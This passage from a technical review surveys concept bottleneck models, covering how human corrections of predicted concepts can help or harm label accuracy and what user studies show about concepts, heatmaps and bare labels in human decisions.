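Too weak a concept loss can remove the benefit of correcting concepts. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with a concept loss weight of λ = 0.01 instead of 1, replacing its predicted scores with the true values slightly increased the error. The label predictor had learned to use scores that did not closely match the findings, and the corrections removed information it relied on. A linear label predictor also gained less from corrections than the small three-layer network, although the two were about equally accurate beforehand, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

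For birds, one correction covers a whole group of related concepts. If someone corrects the wing color to red, the program also marks the wing as not black, not blue and so on. Corrections helped the independent and sequential models, but large improvements required correcting several groups, partly because the program chose the groups at random. The joint model, the most accurate of the three without corrections, did not improve. A version of it whose label predictor took probabilities instead of logits did improve, though it started from a higher error.

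These results rest on optimistic assumptions about human corrections. Koh and colleagues point out that the simulated expert never makes a mistake and that all birds of a species have the same concept values. Correcting every concept therefore amounts to giving the model the species' concept values from a table. The knee labels are more realistic, because most came from a single radiologist. Koh and colleagues take this as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but say that careful studies with people are needed to show it. In one such study, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants' corrections often made the concepts more accurate without improving the label.

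### Choosing what to correct first

Checking all 112 attributes for every photograph would be tedious. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of choosing which concept to correct next. On birds, halving the species error took 43 corrections in random order but only 12 when starting with the most uncertain concepts, those with probabilities closest to 0.5.

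Uncertainty alone can waste a question. A "forked tail" probability of 0.5 is as uncertain as possible, but if its weights in the label predictor are all zero, correcting it changes nothing. Another of Shin and colleagues' criteria therefore estimates the effect on the label:

expected change = *p* × (change if present) + (1 − *p*) × (change if absent),

where *p* is the concept's predicted probability and each change measures how far the label probabilities would move. Scoring 112 concepts this way takes 226 runs of the label predictor, which costs very little compared with an expert's time when the predictor is a single linear layer.

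This criterion worked best on SkinCon, a set of skin images that dermatologists labelled with concepts, but its advantage over random choice was smaller there than the gains on birds. A related criterion, based on the largest expected drop in uncertainty about the label, did worse than random choice on birds when the model was trained sequentially or jointly. The best criterion therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

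The effect of corrections also depends on which concepts are corrected and how the corrections are divided among images. When Shin and colleagues corrected whole groups of bird concepts, they had to correct 11 of the 28 groups to halve the error if they chose groups at random, and 7 if they chose them by uncertainty. Sharing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of images worked better than giving every image the same number, because easy images need few or none.

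A model can also use one answer to update its other concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model with an exact joint distribution over the concepts, which makes it easy to calculate how much each answer should reduce uncertainty about the label. When questions about birds were chosen by this calculation, the area under the model's curve of accuracy against number of corrections was 99.27%, compared with 96.24% for a CBM with yes-or-no scores. The model also scored higher when questions were chosen at random, so its advantage did not come only from choosing better questions.

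### When the right answer is the wrong input

Correcting concepts in any order can't eliminate the error if the concept list leaves out information that the label depends on. Shin and colleagues found that correcting every concept reduced the species error to zero on CUB but left an error of about 29% on SkinCon. With sequential and joint training, corrections on SkinCon raised the average error, whichever criterion was used to choose them. In an experiment with artificial data where half of the relevant concepts were hidden, an error of about 13% remained after all the available concepts were corrected.

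Hidden body parts cause a different problem. Some implementations set a concept to zero if the annotator could not see the part. Shin and colleagues tested this on bird photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly. The corrections should have had no effect, but the species error rose to more than seven times its original level. The model learned from labels that record a black tern's wings as black even when they are out of view, so setting that concept to zero replaces a correct value with a wrong one. Koh and colleagues avoid this mistake by leaving the scores for hidden parts unchanged.

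A correction can also mislead the model when the part is visible. Most of the black terns in CUB have black underparts, but some have white ones. Majority voting labels them all as having black underparts, so a birder who correctly reports white ones can make the model more likely to predict the wrong species. Shin and colleagues warn that with concepts such as race, the same procedure could make correct predictions depend on whether a person matches the majority in their occupation.

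### Experts who make mistakes

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested a CBM on a synthetic robot classification task, with corrections from three sources. Without corrections, the model's accuracy was 83.9%.

| Source of corrections | At most one concept | At most three | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 95.2% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Expert | 89.8% | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| Language model | 84.7% | 85.1% | 87.5% |

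The expert's first correction helped, but allowing two more did not. When the expert corrected every concept, the gain was only half that from perfect corrections. A model that responds strongly to corrections is not always safer when the person correcting it makes mistakes. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that the models that gained most from correct interventions also lost most from incorrect ones.

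Correcting a concept barely changes the predictions of some models. The robot study includes a probabilistic CBM that replaces a corrected concept with one of two learned vectors, for "present" and "absent". Training had made the two vectors nearly identical, so the label predictor received almost the same input either way. The model gave every robot the same label, and corrections rarely changed it.

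A model could also learn when to defer to a particular expert. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that, for each concept and for the final label, either makes the prediction itself or defers to a person. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, whoever gives it, and deferring adds a penalty of λ. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the model is wrong about a half-hidden beak 30% of the time. Deferring to a birder who is wrong 15% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25, which is less than 0.30, so the model should defer. If the birder is wrong 25% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.35 and the model should predict the concept itself.

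In an experiment on the CUB bird dataset, Pugnana and colleagues simulated fallible experts by drawing concept answers at random according to the uncertainty that CUB's annotators had reported. Letting the model defer concepts to these experts gave no advantage over deferring only the species. This is unsurprising, because CBMs already match CUB's species-level labels more often than the crowdworkers do.

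Deferral looked more useful in a single example. For an image of a sparrow partly hidden by grass, the model deferred on five of the 112 concepts. Not all the answers it received were right, but they changed the prediction from the wrong species to the correct one.

If the person knows the label, it may be better to ask for the label than for the concepts. Pugnana and colleagues tested this on small photographs whose concepts could not distinguish a deer from a cat. With no penalty for asking, a model that could defer to a person only on concepts reached 90.7% accuracy. One that could also defer on the final label reached 98.4%, while still making 81.6% of the final predictions itself.

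### How a correct correction can do harm

Even accurate corrections can make a right prediction wrong. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), raising the scores of all concepts labelled as present increased accuracy on birds from 76.46% to 83.16%. These corrections fixed 60.67% of the original mistakes but made 9.92% of the originally correct predictions wrong.

One reason is that mistakes can cancel out. If one wrong score adds 2 to the cuckoo logit and another subtracts 2, correcting only one leaves the logit off by 2. Correcting both fixes this, but a busy user may stop after the first.

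Unnamed units can make the predicted label wrong even after someone corrects every named concept. Suppose a bird belongs to species A exactly when its beak is curved. The beak score is wrong for 10% of photographs, and an unnamed unit is 1 exactly when the score is wrong. The label predictor accepts the score if the unit is 0 and reverses it if the unit is 1. If someone corrects a wrong score, the unit is still 1, so the predictor reverses the corrected score and gets the species wrong.

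| Share of photographs | Beak score | Unnamed unit | Label before correction | Label after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Right | 0 | Right | Right |
| 10% | Wrong | 1 | Right | Wrong |

When a birder corrects a wrong score, the unit stays at 1, so the label predictor reverses the corrected score. The label error rises from 0% before any correction to 10% afterward, even though every correction was accurate.

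This invented model exactly meets both of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage. The unit adds no information about the species once the true beak shape is known, and the score is as informative as the true beak shape once the unit is known. A real encoder is unlikely to learn this, because it could lower its concept loss by using the unit's information to make the score more accurate.

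### A theorem about harmful corrections

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues prove a similar result for incomplete concept lists in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026). They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts as the average label loss after the correction minus the average label loss before it. For any concept error rate *p* between 0 and ½ and any positive number *n*, they prove that there is a model that meets the localization condition exactly and misses the sufficiency condition by only the entropy of *p*, but in which correcting the concept raises the expected squared error of the label by at least *np*.

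The proof uses a known concept *C* and a missing concept *U*, each equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is *Y* = *C* + *bU*, where *b* = √(*n* + 1). The score *Ĉ* is wrong with probability *p*, and an unnamed unit *Z* is 1 when *Ĉ* and *U* differ and 0 otherwise. The label predictor recovers *U* from *Ĉ* and *Z*, then computes *Ĉ* + *bU*.

Before the correction, the model always gets *U* right. A wrong score changes the label by 1, so the average squared error is *p*. After the correction, *C* is right, but comparing it with the old value of *Z* gives the wrong *U* whenever the score had been wrong. The label is then off by *b*, so the average squared error is *b*²*p*. The error increases by (*b*² − 1)*p* = *np*. With *p* = 0.1 and *b* = 3, it rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

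Increasing *b* can make the harm arbitrarily large, but it also spreads out the labels. Their variance is (1 + *b*²)/4, and the harm in this construction is always less than 4*p* times that variance. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that severe harm is likely when a model's concept errors are rare. Espinosa Zarlenga, who also co-wrote the new paper, had already warned that no property of the concept representation alone can ensure useful corrections, because their usefulness also depends on the label predictor.

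### Training for incomplete corrections

The full-correction loss that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed trains a model to predict well when all its concepts are correct. Verghese and colleagues point out that users rarely correct them all, so they add a loss for the steps in between. Training repeatedly picks a random set of concepts *S* that are already corrected and one more concept *i*. The monotonic loss is the average of

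max(0, label loss with *S* and *i* corrected − label loss with only *S* corrected).

Suppose the label loss is 0.50 before any correction, 0.54 after the first and 0.45 after the second. The monotonic loss adds a penalty of 0.04 for the first correction and none for the second. The full-correction loss would use only the 0.45. Verghese and colleagues prevent the monotonic loss from directly changing the concept scores, because the model might otherwise reduce the penalty by making its concept predictions less accurate. The loss can still change the unnamed units and the label predictor.

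They tested this on CUB with 80 different lists of 50 concepts. Each model was a hybrid with 32 unnamed units on a frozen CLIP encoder, and the researchers corrected its concepts in 512 random orders. Without either extra loss, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average label loss by 0.0198. With the full-correction loss, it decreased the label loss by 0.0019 on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the model was still worse at some point than with no correction. Adding the monotonic loss reduced that share to 51.4% and cut the largest harm during correction from an average of 0.0054 to 0.0004.

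These harms are small. An increase of 0.0054 in this loss corresponds to multiplying the probability of the right species by about 0.995. The 91.2% also counts any increase above 0.00000001, so it shows that harmful states are common but not that they matter much. But each figure averages the loss over all the test photographs, so gains for some birds can mask larger harm to others.

The extra losses had little effect on species accuracy, which stayed around 78%, but made concept predictions slightly less accurate. Corrections did more harm when the concept list explained less of the species information, which fits the idea that unnamed units are part of the cause. Almudévar and colleagues also found that correcting several concepts can increase a CBM's error, which they attribute to leaked information.

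Verghese and colleagues trained and tested with concepts corrected in random order. A user who starts with the most uncertain concepts would follow a different order, which they leave to future work.

### Correcting a standard network

Koh and colleagues saw no clear way to make this kind of correction in a standard network. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a three-step method. They train a probe to read the concepts from a layer's representation *z*, find a nearby representation *z*′ from which the probe reads the corrected concepts, and run the rest of the network on *z*′. To find *z*′, they minimise

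λ × concept loss of the probe on *z*′ + distance between *z* and *z*′.

Suppose the representation is (3, 1) and a linear probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) gives "curved beak" a logit of 2.6. The smallest edit that lowers the logit to −2 moves the representation 4.6 units against the probe's direction, to (0.24, −2.68). In a network with cuckoo weights (2, −1), this edit lowers the cuckoo logit from 5 to 3.16. In a network with cuckoo weights (4, −3), the cuckoo logit stays at 9 because these weights are at right angles to the probe's direction, even though the probe detects curved beaks equally well in both networks.

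Laguna and colleagues found that correcting concepts improved ordinary networks trained on photographs of animals but had no useful effect on ordinary chest x-ray networks. A probe could predict the x-ray concepts from such a network's representation about as well as a CBM could (average AUC of 0.743 against 0.744), so the representation contained the concepts, but the later layers apparently did not depend much on them.

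Fine-tuning changed this. Laguna and colleagues define intervenability as the average drop in label loss after a correction. They can compute its gradient, so they can train a network to increase it. They trained only the layers after the representation to predict the label from edited representations. This needed concept labels for a small validation set, but not for the main training set. The fine-tuned x-ray networks gained more from corrections than CBMs did. They were also more accurate before any correction, with an AUC of 0.808, compared with 0.789 for the original network and 0.765 for the CBM.

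The x-ray task favours corrections because the correct concepts nearly determine the label. The label is whether the x-ray shows any finding, and the concepts are 13 other labels taken from the same radiologists' reports. Fine-tuning also changes how the network uses its representation, so testing whether the original network relied on a concept requires editing the original, even if its predictions hardly change.

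Espinosa Zarlenga's network, trained with the full-correction loss but no concept loss, shows that a network can be trained from the start to respond to corrections. Twenty-two of its neurons came to match concepts, with a mean ROC-AUC of about 81%, and correcting them improved species accuracy even though the other neurons still passed information to the label. The full-correction loss also made large hybrids and joint models with logits correctable, which they had not been before. But this loss requires concept labels during training, so it cannot make an existing network correctable without retraining.

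## Do people decide better with concepts, heatmaps or only the predicted label?

People overlook features, misjudge them or simply accept what the model predicts, unlike the programs that simulate corrections. In studies of real decisions, people usually did better with a model's help than without it. Adding a heatmap or a list of concepts to the predicted label helped much less, and sometimes made decisions worse.

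### What a study has to compare

A study of explanations needs at least three groups: people who work unaided, people who see only the predicted label, and people who see the label with an explanation. Without the second group, researchers can't tell whether an improvement came from the explanation or from the label alone. They also need separate results for the cases the model gets wrong, because an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people agree with the model more often.

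Suppose a model chooses between two species and is right 80% of the time. If people accept 85% of its correct labels and 85% of its wrong ones, they will be right in 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71% of cases. If a persuasive explanation leads them to accept every label, their accuracy rises to 80%, although they no longer catch any mistakes.

Many studies collect opinions instead of decisions. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, asked 65 graduate students whether heatmaps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. Such ratings do not show whether the students could tell a right answer from a wrong one. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that an AI should explain its diagnosis. The physicians rated a box around the relevant area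 combined with a written report highest. But across all types of explanation, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes a design that directly measures reliance on the model. Participants look for features such as bone spurs in an x-ray and record a diagnosis. They then see the model's label, its confidence score and a Grad-CAM heatmap, and diagnose again. Comparing the two diagnoses shows who changed their mind and in which direction. The design cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the heatmap because participants see both at once.

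### Convincing heatmaps for wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 online studies with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a bird photograph with a Grad-CAM heatmap for the model's prediction and judged whether the prediction was right. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

In another task, participants saw four heatmaps of the same photograph, each for a different species, with the species names hidden. When the model was right, they picked the heatmap for the true species 71.2% of the time. When it was wrong, they did so 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Yet they could identify the heatmap for the wrongly predicted species in 53.6% of these cases. The heatmap for the predicted species therefore often stood out, which helps people identify the true species only when the prediction is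 correct.

Kim and colleagues hid the names so that participants could not rely on what they knew about birds. This left no useful comparison group, because people with neither names nor heatmaps would have had no basis for a decision. *HIVE* therefore cannot show whether a heatmap helps someone who already knows the predicted label.

### Adding a heatmap to the label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people photographs from ImageNet or of dog breeds, along with a CNN's label and confidence score, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants saw nothing else, some also saw a heatmap, and others also saw the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class. Two-thirds of the labels were wrong, half of them because the researchers had slightly altered the image to fool the network.

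| | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| With Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| With extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| With a map of the most noticeable object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| With three similar photographs | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Extremal perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that keeps the network most confident. On ImageNet, the three types of heatmap did not differ significantly, and the similar photographs worked best. On dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate with extremal perturbation or the similar photographs than with only the label and confidence score. Most participants were not dog experts, and a photograph of a nearly identical breed can make a wrong label look right.

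Heatmaps did better when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest to match how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, automatically accepting labels above a fixed confidence level gave 80.79% accuracy. People with the label and confidence score reached 84.79%, and people who also had a heatmap reached up to 88.77%. However, the map of the most noticeable object gave a similar benefit, even though it came from a separate network and showed nothing about the classifier. At least part of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than information about the classifier, such as drawing attention to the object.

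On dog images, people shown heatmaps were less accurate than the automatic rule (81.14%), while people shown similar photographs were slightly more accurate (82.88%). Similar photographs also did better than Grad-CAM in a test with only 11 machine learning researchers. Medical experts may respond differently. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which explanations based on features of the individual x-ray helped radiologists more than explanations based on prototypes.

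### Learning what a model relies on

Heatmaps were more useful for learning how a model behaves. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) showed people images with a model's predictions, with or without heatmaps, and then asked them to predict its output for new images. Participants saw no heatmaps during the test, so they had to rely on a rule they had learned. Each of the 1,150 participants did this for one of three tasks: telling huskies from wolves, where the model relied on the background; classifying leaves; or classifying ImageNet photographs, half of which the model had misclassified.

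The table shows how often people predicted the model's output correctly in the third and last session.

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Map unrelated to the model | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |

Colin and colleagues measure usefulness by dividing accuracy with an explanation by accuracy without one. For Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves, this gives 84.1/62.9 = 1.34. The unrelated map brought no such gain, so people must have learned something about the model from Grad-CAM. This is good evidence that a heatmap can expose a shortcut when it is in an obvious place, such as the snow behind a wolf.

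On ImageNet, none of the six heatmap methods clearly helped people over the three sessions. Automated faithfulness scores did not predict when a method would help. *HIVE* and Nguyen and colleagues also found weak links between people's decisions and automated scores of how well a method locates the object.

### Six concepts for emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, by Bogani, Debole and colleagues, reports two experiments with all the groups needed for this comparison and 705 participants in total. In the first, 363 people did the familiar task of classifying emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts that are partly a matter of judgement, such as "time pressure". In the second, 342 people did the unfamiliar task of distinguishing Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows in CUB photographs, using more visible concepts, such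 as "striped chest".

Each person classified ten items, eight of which the model got right. One group had no help and another saw only the predicted label. The other two groups saw the label and six concepts, each marked as detected or not detected. One of these two groups could also click on a concept to change it and see whether the label changed.

| | No help | Label only | Fixed concepts | Editable concepts |
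|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

For emails, people did significantly better with any of the three kinds of help than with none, and the three kinds did not differ significantly. For sparrows, only the two groups with concepts did significantly better than the group without help. Neither of these groups was significantly more accurate than the label-only group, so this does not show that concepts are better than a label. Anyone who accepted every label would have scored 80%, so the groups with concepts did only two or three percentage points better than the model alone.

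When the model misclassified an email, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. This is the clearest sign that concepts helped people catch errors, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and editable concepts brought no significant improvement.

For sparrows, most of the benefit came when the model was right. People's accuracy was then 74% without help, 85% with the label, 90% with fixed concepts and 89% with editable ones. When the model was wrong, people with editable concepts were right 60% of the time. The overall averages imply about 69% without help, 55% with the label and 50% with fixed concepts, though rounding could shift these estimates by several points. The differences when the model was wrong were not significant, but they give no evidence that concepts protected people from wrong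 labels.

### People who edit and people who don't

Participants were more likely to edit a concept when it disagreed with the dataset's annotations. For sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts that disagreed and 5% of those that agreed. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. Editing was associated with better decisions only for sparrows: participants were right on 88% of the photographs where they edited at least one concept and 79% of those where they edited none.

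About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded these 30 people from the sparrow results, accuracy with editable concepts rose from 83% to 86%, which was significantly higher than with the label alone (p = 0.049). But they excluded people only from the group that could edit. Those who remained may have been more motivated than the label-only group, which still included its least motivated members.

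Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that it explains the whole effect, because the same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement for emails. It did produce a smaller one, raising the editable group's odds of a correct answer from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of people without help. For sparrows, the odds rose from 1.98 to 2.69 times as high. Self-selection could therefore account for much of the sparrow result.

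Better evidence comes from the participants who edited concepts, who were right more often on photographs where they changed a concept than on those where they didn't. The difference therefore isn't only between keen and careless participants. But they may have edited mainly when the features were easy to see, which would also make the species easier to identify.

Correcting the sparrow model's concept predictions could help a lot. Its label predictor identified every test photograph correctly when given the annotated values of all six concepts, but the encoder predicted those concepts poorly. For example, it detected only 30% of the annotated cases of "brown crown", and half of its detections were wrong.

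The interface also renamed some concepts. It displayed "brown crown" as "crested head", which the instructions defined as a small tuft of feathers, and "buff nape" as "warm-coloured eyebrow". The researchers changed the names to make them easier to understand, but a participant who looked for a tuft was checking something different from what the model had learned to detect. A test with matching names might show a larger benefit from editing.

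### Confidence and trust

People's confidence in their decisions is separate from how well they decide. Bogani and colleagues found no effect of concepts on confidence in the email task. For sparrows, people with editable concepts were more confident than people without help (medians of 4 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 6), but not significantly more confident than people who saw only the label.

Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly among the groups with AI help. In both experiments, though, people who had edited concepts agreed less strongly than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice. This may be a reasonable response to seeing the model's mistakes. People shown fixed concepts tended to follow a correct sparrow label less often when more of the concepts were wrong. This tendency was absent when people could edit the concepts, and the difference between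 the two conditions was just significant (p = 0.042).

People may value explanations even when their benefit is unclear. Participants in *HIVE* said they would give up explanations only for a model that was 6.2% more accurate on a low-risk task such as identifying birds, or 10.9% more accurate on a high-risk one such as autonomous driving.

### Heatmaps and concepts together

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues tested concepts and saliency maps in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images using a CBM with 22 concepts. All of them could adjust the concepts with sliders, and half also saw saliency maps. Accuracy was 75.0% without the maps (45 of 60 diagnoses) and 81.7% with them (49 of 60), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

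The experts agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 81.8% of images when they adjusted no concepts and on 65.6% when they adjusted at least one. The second figure is closer to the model's accuracy of 70%, so Furby and colleagues suggest that adjusting concepts with the sliders helped people trust the model to the right degree. The experts may also have used the sliders mainly when they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

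In a second experiment, 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack in eight groups of 13. An accurate or a less accurate model suggested each move. Showing concepts, such as the total of the player's cards, raised accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with the accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the less accurate one. Together these gains were significant (p = 0.042), but sliders brought no significant further gain. Bogani and colleagues criticise the small groups and the use of sliders for concepts that are either true or false.

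These experiments tested heatmaps only as an addition to concepts, so they do not show which works better alone. A heatmap can also make people doubt a concept they might otherwise accept. *LLEXICORP* (2025) pairs each named concept with a map of where it appears, and participants agreed with the highlighted areas only 61% of the time. When they accepted both the concept and its location, they found the explanation useful 89% of the time.

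Doctors may ignore a correct prediction if they think the heatmap highlights the wrong region. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a malignant lesion that the model classified correctly. Seven of eight readers thought that the heatmap highlighted the wrong region, and seven kept their incorrect diagnosis of a benign lesion. This is one case, chosen because it was controversial, and the readers may have had other reasons for keeping their diagnosis. In the same study, eight radiologists corrected the model's descriptions of the lesions. The model's performance improved with some readers' corrections and worsened with others', but most of the changes were not significant.

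### How many concepts can people use?

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested longer lists of concepts with 125 online participants. Participants marked which concepts they could see in a photograph of a scene. The interface used their answers to calculate a score for each of four possible scenes, and participants then guessed which scene the model had predicted. A comparison group saw example photographs instead of concepts.

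| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Present concepts recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Model's prediction identified | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

The accuracies in the last row are for the scene with the highest score when the scores are calculated from the concepts that participants marked. With longer lists, participants took more time and missed more concepts, and they didn't find it easier to predict the model's answer. Even short lists were hardly better than example photographs.

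Participants who had to choose between simpler and more accurate explanations mostly chose shorter lists: 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a maximum of 32. This limit is based mostly on preferences, since the experiment found no sudden drop in performance at 32 and did not test recognition with longer lists. At the pace at which the 32-concept group marked concepts, going through the 112 concepts of the standard bird model would take more than two and a half minutes per photograph, and the 2,648 concepts of the ImageNet model about an hour, though checking a CBM's scores may be quicker than marking every concept from scratch.

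Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts for this reason. For the sparrows, they started with the CUB concepts that differ between the two species, dropped those that seemed too subjective, and used only photographs that showed all the relevant body parts. Their results therefore show how people use a short list under favourable conditions. Someone using the full bird model would also have to handle hidden body parts and decide which of the 112 scores to check first.

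The choice between two species also made the task easier, because anyone who correctly rejected "Le Conte's sparrow" had found the right answer. With 200 species, someone who rejects "black-billed cuckoo" still has 199 others to consider. Bogani and colleagues note that CBMs could be more useful in such tasks, because people are less sure of their own answers, but that the extra concepts could also overwhelm them.

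Showing only the concepts that contributed most would shorten the list, but it would make some mistakes harder to correct. A birder could remove a concept that the model had wrongly detected, but might never see one it had missed.
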